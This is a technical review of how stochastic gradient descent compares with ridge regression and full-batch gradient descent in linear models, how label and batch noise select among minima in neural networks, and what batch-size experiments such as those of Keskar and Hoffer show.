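With infinitely many weights, SGD at the largest step size fits noise in the equivalent of only 13 directions. The best step size depends on the true weights. If they are all 1, the largest step size is best, because a smaller one leaves too much unlearned. If only the first is non-zero, a step size of 0.01 is better, because SGD then learns that weight almost completely and fits less noise.

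### One pass against a tuned ridge penalty

Ridge regression has nearly the same formula, with the penalty λ in place of 1/(ηN). In steep directions, ridge keeps shrinking weights that the data determine well, while SGD learns them almost completely. Ridge has the advantage in very flat directions because a user can make λ as small as they like, whereas a single pass of SGD cannot make 1/(ηN) much smaller than 1/n without steps so long that training becomes unstable.

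The 2021 comparison of SGD with ridge by Zou and colleagues shows what these differences cost in examples. They let ridge use its best penalty and SGD its best constant step size, with SGD returning the average of the second half of its run. They considered only cases in which ridge has an excess risk below σ². For normally distributed inputs, they proved that SGD is at most a constant factor worse than ridge if it has

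(1 + R²) · κ · ln(a)

times as many examples. R² is the ratio of signal to noise, the quantity a depends on R, κ and the sample size, and κ measures how steeply the spectrum falls over its first n directions. It equals the sum of all the curvatures divided by n times the nth curvature.

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 weights, κ is about 7.5 if h_i = 1/i and about 1,600 if h_i = 1/i². The result is therefore useful when h_i falls slowly. A factor of ln² n more examples is enough for SGD if h_i falls no faster than 1/i, the number of weights is at most proportional to n, and R² is constant. If the true weights also point in a random direction, SGD needs no extra examples.

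SGD can need κ times as many examples as ridge. Suppose both have 1,000 examples and the problem has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.0001. Unpenalised least squares solves this problem easily. SGD with a step size of 1 covers only about a tenth of the distance to the true weight in the flat direction, however large that weight is.

In the other direction, Zou and colleagues found problems where ridge needs almost the square of SGD's number of examples. In one of them, the signal lies in a single direction of curvature 1, and a great many flat directions have squared curvatures adding up to about 1. Leaving out constants, ridge then has an excess risk of

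λ² + 1/(nλ²)

The first term comes from shrinking the one useful weight and the second from fitting noise in the flat directions. Their product is 1/n for any λ, so their sum is at least 2/√n. SGD can use a much higher cut-off, 1/ln n, because it still learns the useful weight almost completely. Its excess risk is about ln² n/n. With a million examples, the excess risk is 0.00019 for SGD and 0.002 for ridge. Ridge would need about 100 million examples to match what SGD achieves with one million.

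Their simulations with 200 weights agree with the theory. When the true weights were all equal, the hardest case for SGD, the number of examples it needed grew nearly in proportion to ridge's. When the true weights were concentrated in the steep directions, SGD needed far fewer.

Gradient noise plays no part in this advantage. It comes from the shape of the filter, and GD has the same filter.

### Fitting the noise harmlessly

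An exact fit reproduces the random errors in the targets, but its excess risk can still go to zero as n grows. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler showed this in 2020 for the minimum-norm exact fit and called it benign overfitting. It happens only when the data covariance has a particular kind of spectrum.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions of curvature 0.1 and a million directions of curvature 0.000001. The part of each input that lies in the flat directions has squared length of about 1, while the inner product of two such parts is typically about 0.001. These parts are therefore nearly orthogonal, and the model can fit the error in each target almost entirely along that example's own direction. A new example barely overlaps with any of these directions, so the fitted errors hardly affect its prediction. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues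 for the smallest-norm exact fit is then about 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.011 times the noise variance, up to a constant factor.

The flat directions also act as a ridge penalty. Ridge predictions depend on the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs, and the penalty adds nλ to its diagonal. Since the flat parts are nearly perpendicular and have equal length, they add about the same amount, 1, to each diagonal entry. The effective penalty for the steep directions is therefore

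λ + (sum of the flat curvatures)/n

In this example it never falls below 0.001, even when λ = 0.

The excess risk of an exact fit vanishes only if the spectrum is long and flat. Among spectra of the form i^(−a) (ln i)^(−b), this requires a = 1 and a large enough b. With h_i = 1/i², the exact fit's excess risk stays high however many examples there are. For the same spectrum, the bound for averaged SGD in the 2021 paper on constant step sizes by Zou and colleagues shrinks as 1/√n, because one pass of SGD does not fit the directions with small eigenvalues.

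SGD can also overfit benignly. In their simulations with 2,000 weights, SGD reached a training loss below the noise level on two spectra but predicted well on only one of them. On a third spectrum, it predicted well without fitting the training set closely.

### Noise over many passes

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the noise because one-pass SGD also uses fresh examples. In least squares, multi-pass SGD with random draws follows GD's path on average, and Paquette and colleagues calculated exactly how much the fluctuations around that path add when the dimension is high.

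They replace SGD with a continuous random process, which they call homogenised SGD. Suppose every input has length 1, each batch has one example, there is no ridge penalty and L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖² is the total training loss. If time t counts passes over the data, the process is

dW = −η∇L(W) dt + η √[(2/n) L(W) XᵀX] dB

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The noise shrinks with the training loss and is strongest in steep directions. As the dimension grows, the training loss and population risk of SGD converge to those of this process, and η does not have to be small.

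Both quantities then follow non-random curves. If Ψ(s) is the training loss after s passes and R(w) the population risk, the population risk of SGD after t passes is

R(gradient flow at time t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s) Ψ(s) ds

K(t, s) = (η²/n) · trace[XᵀX R″ e^(−2ηXᵀX(t−s))]

R″ is the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk. The integral adds up the noise from every earlier time s, which is proportional to the training loss at that time, and the exponential shrinks older noise. The training loss Ψ obeys the same equation with XᵀX in place of R″. Ψ then appears on both sides, which makes this a Volterra equation that can be solved numerically.

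The integral has no negative terms, so if gradient flow overfits, SGD overfits too. The same holds when the test data come from a different distribution, provided the risk is still convex in the weights.

The extra risk is often small. With a constant step size η, it settles at a level proportional to η times the final training loss, so it disappears if the step size shrinks to zero or the model interpolates. Single runs on the image dataset CIFAR-5m closely followed the predicted curves. These runs used 6,000 random features of each image as inputs and between 4,000 and 40,000 examples.

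SGD does have an advantage, which is speed. Paquette and colleagues call it implicit conditioning. GD has to keep its steps short enough for the steepest direction, so one pass over the data buys one short step. SGD takes n steps per pass, each on a single input of length 1, and the average curvature limits their size. Let h_max and h_min be the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX. The number of passes that SGD needs for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to

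1/h_min

GD with momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one and is the fastest kind of full-batch method in this setting. It needs a number of passes over the data proportional to √(h_max/h_min). If h_min is 0.01 and h_max is 1,000, this quantity is about 316, compared with 100 for SGD, so SGD is faster. If h_max is 4, it falls to 20 while the SGD quantity stays at 100, so momentum is faster. On common image datasets, a few eigenvalues are very large and the comparison favoured SGD, but full-batch momentum can do better on uncorrelated Gaussian inputs.

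Because experiments have finite training budgets, SGD can reach a lower population risk than full-batch gradient descent simply by training faster. A fair test of the noise's effect has to give the full-batch method enough steps to catch up.

Zou and colleagues (2022) prove the same ordering without taking a high-dimensional limit. When the model can interpolate, GD has a lower expected excess risk than SGD for every step size and number of steps, so the best-tuned GD also beats the best-tuned SGD. For h_i = 1/i², reaching an excess risk of order 1/√n takes GD on the order of n steps, or n² single-example gradients, while SGD needs about n^1.5 steps of one gradient each.

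With 10,000 examples, GD would need 100 million gradients and SGD a million, but the proven bound for SGD also includes a factor of ln^3.5 n, about 2,400 at this size, which more than cancels the saving. Their simulation gives better evidence of a saving. In it, SGD needed more steps than GD to reach a given risk, but fewer gradients.

### Early-stopped GD against ridge and one-pass SGD

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved that gradient flow's error is at most 1.69 times ridge's, but for predictions on new inputs they proved this only when the true weights are equally large on average in every direction. Wu and colleagues removed that condition and showed that, for any ridge penalty, gradient descent can be stopped at a point where its excess risk is at most a constant times ridge's, with high probability over the training inputs. The constant may be larger than 1.69. The proof assumes that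 the inputs are built from independent components without heavy tails and that the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded.

The proof compares how the two methods shrink the training data. In a direction of curvature h, ridge divides by h + λ. The 2022 paper by Zou and colleagues had shown that GD divides by a quantity between ½(h + 1/(ηt)) and h + 2/(ηt). GD therefore fits at most about twice as much noise as ridge with λ = 1/(ηt), or four times as much in squared terms, and misses no more of the signal than ridge with λ = 2/(ηt).

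GD can also be much better than ridge, for example on some problems with spectra of the form h_i = i^(−a). Here r measures how strongly the true weights concentrate in the steep directions. The fastest excess risk rate that any method can guarantee on all problems with a given a and r is n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), and GD reaches it for every a above 1 and every r. Ridge reaches it only when r is at most 1, because it keeps shrinking weights in the steep directions. SGD reaches it, up to logarithmic factors, only when r is at least (a − 1)/(2a), because one pass is too short to learn the flat directions.

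For a = 2 and 10,000 examples, leaving out constants, these rates give:

- 0.07 for GD and ridge and 0.16 for SGD when r = 0.1, where much of the signal lies in flat directions.
- 0.0002 for GD and SGD and 0.0006 for ridge when r = 3, where nearly all of it lies in steep ones.

### A problem where SGD wins

GD does not always match one-pass SGD. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with at least n² directions. One direction has curvature n^(−0.9) and contains all the signal, with a true weight of n^0.45, so failing to learn it results in a risk of 1. The other directions have equal, very small curvatures that sum to about 1.

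On the training set, the flat parts of the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, as in benign overfitting. GD can therefore fit part of every training target with weights in the flat directions. This shrinks the prediction errors and therefore the gradient that raises the useful weight. When the fit is exact, GD has learned only about n^0.1/(1 + n^0.1) of that weight. Stopping earlier leaves more of it unlearned, so the excess risk of GD is at least of order n^(−0.2) for any stopping time.

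One-pass SGD also puts some weight on the flat directions, but this does not help it predict the next example, which has its own private direction. The prediction error on each new example therefore still reflects all the remaining error in the useful weight. That remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and SGD's excess risk is at most of order (ln n)/n. The result holds even when the targets contain no noise.

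In this construction, SGD overtakes GD only at around 10³⁰ examples. With 10,000 examples and the step sizes in the theorem, SGD has an excess risk of at least 0.76, compared with about 0.08 for GD run to an exact fit without noise in the targets. The construction proves that GD cannot match SGD on every problem, but it is no reason to prefer SGD at a realistic sample size.

Wu and colleagues also found a condition under which GD is never more than a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD. For every threshold μ, the sum of the curvatures below μ, divided by μ, must be at most a constant times the number of directions with curvature above μ. If h_i = 1/i² and μ = 0.01, the quotient is 9.5 and the count is 9. In the constructed problem with 10,000 examples and μ just below the useful curvature, they are about 4,000 and 1.

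Spectra that fall exponentially or as i^(−a) with a above 1 satisfy the condition. A spectrum of the form i^(−1) (ln i)^(−a) violates it. The long, flat tail of this spectrum allows benign overfitting, in which an exact fit is harmless, but it also slows GD down.

### Different rivals, different answers

SGD beats ridge in one of these papers, always loses to GD in another and sometimes beats GD in a third. These results appear to conflict because the papers differ in how they run SGD and which methods they compare it with.

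| Paper | How SGD uses the data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2021 | one pass, fresh examples | tuned ridge | SGD is nearly as good on slowly falling spectra and sometimes far better |
| Paquette and colleagues, 2022 | many passes, random draws | gradient flow on the same training set | noise never lowers the risk |
| Zou and colleagues, 2022 | many passes, random draws | GD with the same steps on the same training set | noise always raises the risk |
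| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | one pass, fresh examples | tuned ridge and early-stopped GD | GD is never much worse than ridge; GD and SGD can each beat the other |

Only the two comparisons with multi-pass SGD isolate the effect of the noise, and in both the noise is harmful or at best harmless. When one-pass SGD beats GD run on the training set, its advantage comes from seeing fresh examples, as in the worst-case theorems.

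The order of the examples matters too. Wu and colleagues point out that SGD that shuffles the training set and uses every example once per pass can always do at least as well as both GD and one-pass SGD. It is one-pass SGD if it stops after the first pass, and it approaches gradient flow with tiny steps and many passes. SGD that draws examples at random with replacement can't reproduce one-pass SGD, because it starts repeating examples before it has used all of them. Nobody yet knows whether shuffled SGD can do better than the better of GD and one-pass SGD on a given problem.

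## How noise can choose among many minima, 2020 to 2026

In least squares, gradient noise does not change which exact fit SGD reaches, and it never gives multi-pass SGD a lower risk than GD on the same data. Both results depend on predictions being linear in the weights. In a linear model the minimisers form a flat set, and the training loss has the same curvature at all of them.

A neural network's predictions depend on products of its weights, so the weights that minimise the training loss can form a curved set, called a manifold. Beneventano (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, compares this set to a river that a hiker wants to reach. Every point on the river is equally low, but different routes down the mountain end at different points. The loss rises more steeply around some points than around others, and models at different points can make different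 predictions on new data. Noise can move the weights along the manifold while the training loss stays near its minimum.

### Two weights that multiply

The smallest example is the product model from the start of this reference, in which two weights u and v give the prediction uv. Suppose there is one training target y, the loss is ½(uv − y)², and the engineer adds label noise, so that each step uses either y + ½ or y − ½ as its target. Let r be the residual, meaning the prediction minus the target in use. SGD replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru, and squaring gives

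u² → u² − 2ηruv + η²r²v²

v² → v² − 2ηruv + η²r²u²

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the middle terms, so each step turns u² − v² into

(1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, call (u² − v²)/2 the charge, by analogy with conserved quantities in physics. Gradient flow conserves the charge exactly, but finite steps shrink it by an amount that depends on r², so the shrinkage does not average out when r changes sign.

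Without label noise, GD's residual soon vanishes and the imbalance u² − v² stops changing. If y = 1, η = 0.1 and GD starts at u = 2 and v = 0.4, it stops at about u = 2.02 and v = 0.495, and the imbalance falls by only about 0.06 per cent.

Label noise keeps r at about ±0.5 even when uv = 1. Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance by 0.9975, so the imbalance halves in about 277 steps. The table shows a run that starts at an exact fit, and it leaves out the small fluctuations of uv.

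| Steps | u | v | u² − v² | Curvature u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 277 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 1.88 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.02 |

The last column is the curvature of the loss perpendicular to the curve of exact fits. Since u² + v² = (u − v)² + 2uv, and uv is the same for every exact fit, the curvature is smallest where u and v are equal, so label noise moves the weights towards the flattest exact fit. The drift is slow because it is proportional to η². With η = 0.01, the imbalance takes about 27,700 steps to halve.

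### When the drift changes the predictions

Every point on uv = 1 makes the same prediction, so the drift matters only when the model has several such products. Let the prediction be Σ w_i x_i, where each w_i is a product u_i v_i, and take three training examples with target 2:

(1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1)

The exact fits are the weights of the form (2 − t, t, t, t). The shortest is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the sparsest (the one with the most zeros) is (2, 0, 0, 0).

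A small step changes w_i by about −ηr x_i(u_i² + v_i²), where u_i² + v_i² equals the square root of (u_i² − v_i²)² + 4w_i². If the imbalances are large and equal, this factor is about the same for every weight, as in an ordinary linear model, and a run that starts with every w_i at zero reaches the shortest fit. If the imbalances are tiny, the factor is about 2|w_i|, so weights that are already large grow fastest. The first input agrees with the targets on all three examples and the others on only two, so the first weight becomes the largest and the run ends near the sparsest fit.

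Label noise shrinks the imbalances even after SGD has reached an exact fit, so it moves SGD from the first kind of behaviour to the second. Once u_i² and v_i² are equal, the total curvature is 2Σ|w_i|, which is 6 at the shortest fit and 4 at the sparsest.

Whether this drift helps depends on the true weights. If the target is twice the first input, the sparsest fit predicts perfectly, while the shortest has a mean squared error of 1 on random inputs of ±1. If the true weights are (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the two errors are swapped, so the drift makes predictions worse.

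### General theories of label noise

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, extended this picture to networks of any depth and width. Consider a model f that fits every training example exactly. They proved that SGD with label noise and a small step size stays near such a point only if the point is a local minimum, among the exact fits, of

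(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(x_i; w)‖²

This is the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output, which equals u² + v² in the product model. For the loss ½(f − y)², it equals the trace of the second-derivative matrix, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

The reason lies in how the weights jitter across the river. Label noise of variance σ² produces gradient noise of variance σ²h in a direction of curvature h, so steep directions get more noise. The full gradient also pulls back more strongly there, in proportion to h. The two effects cancel, and for small steps the weights have a variance of about ησ²/2 in every steep direction. That spread raises the average training loss by ½h · ησ²/2 in each direction, or in total by

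(ησ²/4) × (sum of the curvatures)

The average loss is therefore lower near flatter points in the valley of minima, and the average gradient pushes the weights towards them. The same effect shifts SGD slightly to the flatter side of a convex minimum, but there the full gradient soon balances the push. Along the valley, the full gradient doesn't oppose the pushes, so they add up.

Blanc and colleagues tested this on recovering a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. SGD fitted the measurements quickly with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements fell to zero only with label noise, over a time proportional to 1/η², and otherwise stayed high. They also trained two-layer networks on 12 points in a plane. Ordinary SGD fitted a different curve through the points from each random start, while SGD with label noise gave simple, nearly straight connections between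 them. In one matched pair of runs, the curve's length was about 5.2 without label noise and about 4.3 with it. The effect disappeared when only one layer was trainable, because small changes in the weights then leave the gradient of the output unchanged.

Their theorem describes only a short stretch of the drift. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed it further. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero, of the penalised loss L + λR, with

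λ = ησ²/B

R = −(1/(2η)) Σ ln(1 − ηh_j/2)

The sum runs over the curvatures h_j of the training loss L. For small steps, R is a quarter of their sum, which gives the penalty above when B = 1. Longer steps penalise steep directions more heavily. For a direction of curvature h, the exact penalty is 5 per cent larger than the small-step version at ηh = 0.2 and 2.6 times as large at ηh = 1.8. Momentum multiplies λ by 10 at the usual setting of 0.9.

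The proof requires a smooth model, a step size below the limit at which GD becomes unstable, and a starting point near an exact fit. It guarantees that SGD passes near a stationary point, which might not be the best one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the number of steps is on the order of one million, before counting factors that grow with the number of weights and examples.

Ordinary SGD cannot move from an exact fit, because all its gradients are zero there. Damian and colleagues started ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at weights that fitted every training image but classified only 48 per cent of test images correctly. Training with random label flips brought its test accuracy to within 1 per cent of what ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

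*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves that, as the step size η shrinks to zero and the number of steps grows as 1/η², SGD's position follows a random process that stays on the set of minima. With label noise, this process becomes deterministic and moves along the minima in the direction that reduces the sum of the curvatures fastest. If the noise has equal strength in all directions, the weights also wander at random along the minima, and the drift reduces the product of the non-zero curvatures instead of their sum.

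Their result on predictions concerns products like those in the four-input example. Suppose only κ of the d true weights are non-zero, the targets are exact before SGD adds label noise, and the inputs are random, either normal or ±1. SGD with label noise then recovers the true weights from on the order of κ ln d examples, from almost any starting point. GD with a large starting scale behaves like a linear model and needs on the order of d examples. With 10 non-zero weights out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, SGD with label noise needs about 92 examples and GD needs 10,000.

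GD from a very small initialisation also finds sparse solutions in this model, but the noise removes the dependence on where training begins. The theorem also requires a step size η below a threshold that the proof does not specify, and a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

### Batch noise without label noise

Engineers usually train without label noise, and batch noise vanishes at an exact fit. In *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) showed that batch noise can still affect which exact fit training reaches. A diagonal linear network is a model whose predictor weights are products, as in the four-input example, or equivalently differences of two squares. Suppose every predictor weight starts at zero while the underlying weights start at a scale α. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow from a large α ends near the exact fit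 with the smallest sum of squared weights, and from a small α near the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

Pesme and colleagues proved that SGD ends where gradient flow would have ended from a smaller scale. For the weight on input i, that scale is

α_i = α exp(−2η m_i ∫ L dt)

Here m_i is the average square of input i, L is a quarter of the mean squared training error, and the integral is the area under the training-loss curve. The reasoning behind the formula is the same as for the u² − v² identity. The imbalance in this model is proportional to α², and each step shrinks it in proportion to the squared residual. The total shrinkage is finite because the residuals decay to zero. The shrinkage is larger when the loss falls slowly, so slower training gives a sparser result.

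Pesme and colleagues tested this on 40 examples with 100 inputs, only five of which had non-zero true weights. They ran GD and SGD from the same start with the same step size. SGD had the lower error on new data over a range of starting scales, and they report a difference of more than a factor of ten in the sparsifying effect. They then computed the reduced scale from an SGD run and started GD there. GD converged to the same solution as SGD, which is strong evidence that the smaller effective start explains the difference.

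The two runs differ only in the noise, and the noise helps because the true weights are sparse. When α is very large, both methods reach nearly the same point.

The proof covers a continuous random process that imitates SGD with simplified noise, and only for extremely small steps. With α = 0.05, 40 random examples and true weights whose absolute values add up to 5, the theorem allows a step size of up to about 0.000005. At that step size, the formula gives a reduction of less than 1 per cent in the starting scale. Even at a step size of 0.03, thousands of times larger, the reduction is only about a fifth, so the evidence for a large benefit comes from the experiments.

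García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, removed the need for tiny steps in a related setting, where SGD makes one pass over fresh, normally distributed inputs. As the number of weights grows, the risk and curvature of SGD follow predictable curves, and a continuous random process reproduces these curves even when η does not shrink. In simulations with large steps, the risk sometimes rose sharply while the curvature dropped. Their theorem supports using continuous models at realistic step sizes, but it does not compare SGD with GD.

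### A penalty on the batch gradients

Another account starts from the size of the steps. The formula that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled SGD comes from following what happens when one batch is used after another. Suppose the training set has two batches with losses C₁ and C₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂, and let H₁ and H₂ be their second-derivative matrices. SGD takes a step on the first batch and then computes g₂ at the new point. To second order in η, this adds η²H₂g₁ to the move. In the other order the extra term is η²H₁g₂. The average of the two is

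½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = ¼η²∇‖g₁ + g₂‖² − ¼η²∇(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

Gradient flow over the same period produces the first term on the right as well. The second term remains, and it pushes the weights towards places where the individual batch gradients are short. With m batches, SGD's average path over one pass therefore follows gradient flow on

F_S(w) + (η/(4m)) Σ ‖g_k‖²

The same calculation for GD gives a penalty of (η/4)‖∇F_S‖². The SGD penalty is larger by η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients. For small batches, this difference is proportional to η/B.

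In the product model with targets 0 and 2, each single-example gradient has squared length u² + v² when uv = 1. The penalty is then (η/4)(u² + v²), the same as the label-noise penalty for noise of variance 1. Here the noise comes from the data, because no weights fit both targets.

At an exact fit every batch gradient is zero, so the penalty cannot distinguish one exact fit from another and can affect only the path SGD takes to reach one. The analysis also describes the average over all batch orders and requires ηm to be small. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with 50,000 training examples, ηm is about 39 with batches of 128 and η = 0.1. Smith and colleagues call the small-ηm assumption an extreme approximation, and higher-order terms may matter at practical step sizes.

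Beneventano's demonstration suggests that the order of sampling also matters. GD was fitted to five points arranged in a W and got stuck at a poor local minimum. When SGD started from that minimum, it fluctuated for a while and then escaped to a much better fit. Shuffled SGD escaped sooner than SGD that draws examples with replacement, even though it fluctuated less.

### Drift towards low noise

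On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI safety, johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, gave a more general argument. A batch gradient averages many independent errors, so SGD's path resembles Brownian motion. Where the noise is strong, the weights soon move somewhere else, and where it is weak they linger. They therefore tend to collect in regions of low noise, much as a pollen grain in water of uneven temperature spends more time in the cold part. If V(w) is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, the extra drift is

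−(η/(2B)) ∇·V(w)

Here ∇· means summing the derivatives along each row of the matrix. For the product model with label noise of variance σ² and B = 1, the formula gives a drift of −(ησ²/2)(u, v), which is the negative gradient of the penalty (ησ²/4)(u² + v²).

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that uneven random motion does not always cause a drift. Air molecules travel less easily through the gaps in a pile of rocks than across an open room, but the air in the gaps is no denser. A difference in temperature does change the density, so the reason for the unevenness matters. He wondered if drift depends on whether the size of a random step is set by its starting point or its destination.

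The reply used a random walk over numbered states, in which the walker leaves state k at rate λ_k and is equally likely to go up or down. If p_k is the long-run probability of being in state k, the flows between neighbours balance when p_kλ_k = p_{k−1}λ_{k−1}. The walker is therefore half as likely to be in a state that it leaves at twice the rate. Molecules in the rock pile behave differently from the walker because they enter the gaps no faster than they leave them.

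SGD computes each gradient at the current weights before it moves, so the starting point of each step sets the size of the noise, as in the random walk. Byrnes's objection therefore limits the general physical claim but not the claim about SGD. The argument does not show that low-noise regions contain better models. johnswentworth acknowledged having little theory or evidence on that point, but suspected that the drift favours models with a modular structure.

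### Low noise is not always flat

In the product model, the least noisy exact fit is also the flattest, but Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that this is not always the case. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, and assumed that SGD with tiny steps minimises the loss plus the penalty on batch gradients. Under this assumption, they derived a formula for the sum of the curvatures at the solution that holds for any starting point.

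When a two-layer network has to copy two inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, SGD reaches a total curvature of 8, the lowest possible, if the noise in both targets has variance 1. If the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, it reaches 18.7.

The noisy output causes this because, in the gradient for the second layer, its error multiplies the activity of every hidden unit, including the one that feeds the quiet output. SGD can reduce the gradient noise by making that hidden unit's activity small and its outgoing weight large. The squares of the two weights on the quiet path become about 0.14 and 7.1, whereas the flattest minimum has both weights equal to 1. As the quiet output's noise shrinks towards zero, the curvature grows without limit.

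Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in several non-linear networks, where solutions became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. The sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to GD during training. A theory that SGD noise improves predictions by leading to flatter solutions therefore needs an extra assumption about how label noise is distributed.

### Where the noise changes little

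Noise has less influence on the solution when the weights start out balanced. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied deep linear networks with small starting weights. GD learns the separate patterns in the data one after another, strongest first, with long plateaus in between. The paper found that SGD learns them in the same order but takes longer to learn each one. Without label noise, SGD also ends at the same solution as gradient flow, and with label noise it fluctuates around that solution.

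Their equations assume that neighbouring layers are balanced, as u and v are when u² = v². By the identity for the product model, an imbalance that starts at zero stays at zero, which explains why the noise then makes so little difference. Their experiments gave similar results when the weights were not exactly balanced.

Networks that start with large weights, by contrast, usually train in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that label noise drives a two-layer linear network from this regime into the rich regime, where the weights adapt to the patterns in the data. These two papers are consistent with Li, Wang and Arora's result, in which GD does badly only from large starting weights.

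Ordinary batch noise does not always act like a fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which SGD circles forever, which would be impossible if it were steadily reducing a single function. With such noise, the direction of the drift depends on the current position in a way that no single penalty can reproduce.

### Leaving a sharp minimum

Most of these theories describe SGD staying close to one connected set of minima. With a larger step size η, it can leave a minimum altogether. GD leaves along the direction of largest curvature when η times that curvature exceeds 2. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that SGD leaves partly along flatter directions.

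Researchers started from a rule of thumb that the noise variance in any direction is about twice the training loss times the curvature in that direction. For linear models and some two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, they proved a weaker version, which concerns only how the noise affects the loss and holds regardless of how many weights the model has. The noise therefore grows as soon as a disturbance raises the loss.

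The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* concludes that simple thermal motion, in which particles settle into the lowest places as they cool, is generally a poor description of training, partly because SGD noise depends on the position of the parameters and the curvature of the loss.

Wang and Wu suggest that varying the step size in cycles could make practical use of how SGD escapes. SGD can leave a sharp region while the steps are long, partly along flatter directions, and then settle in a flatter region when the steps shorten.

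## What experiments on neural networks show, 2016 to 2026

Engineers can test theories about noise by changing the batch size, but if the number of passes over the data stays the same, this also changes the number of steps. One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 390 steps with batches of 128 and one step with the full training set, so a full-batch run has no noise but also takes 1/390 as many steps.

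The experiments address whether SGD noise only hinders optimisation, acts like a penalty, or determines which minimum SGD reaches. A penalty can also determine the minimum, so some experiments support both of the last two accounts.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks to recognise images or speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and trained until the loss stopped improving. All the networks classified at least 98 per cent of their training examples correctly, but small batches gave better test accuracy every time. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits to 5.3 points (63.1 against 57.8 per cent) on CIFAR-100, which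 has 100 classes of image. Test accuracy did not peak and then fall during training, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness, as the largest rise in training loss they could find in a small box around the final weights. By this measure the large-batch solutions were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. The loss rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of directions and was fairly flat in the rest. They concluded that noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch training stays in the first one it reaches.

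This was early evidence that noise affects which minimum training reaches, but it is weak evidence that flatness improves predictions. In the product model, sharp and flat minima make the same prediction. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and three co-authors pointed out that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. Researchers have since proposed measures of sharpness that such rescaling doesn't change, but *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) describes the evidence as still mixed.

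The large-batch and small-batch runs also differed in their number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a batch size of 5,000 gives 10 steps per pass through the training data, compared with 195 for a batch size of 256. Training until the loss stops improving does not make up the difference.

### Equal numbers of steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to close the gap by changing how they trained with large batches. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network), using SGD with momentum, and added three changes in turn:

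- They multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which is about 5.7 for batches of 4,096 and 128.
- They changed batch normalisation, a part of many networks that rescales each unit's activity by its average and spread over the current batch. They computed these statistics on groups of 128 examples instead of the whole large batch.
- They trained for as many steps as the small-batch run, which takes 32 times as many passes when the small batch is 128.

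The table gives accuracy on held-out images in per cent, with each column adding a change to the one before.

| Network and dataset | Small batch | Batch of 4,096 | Longer steps | Small groups for normalisation | Equal number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
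| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

With all three changes, large batches did as well as small ones or better, except on the Wide ResNet, where they did 0.13 points worse. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap came from taking too few steps, and that large batches have no inherent disadvantage.

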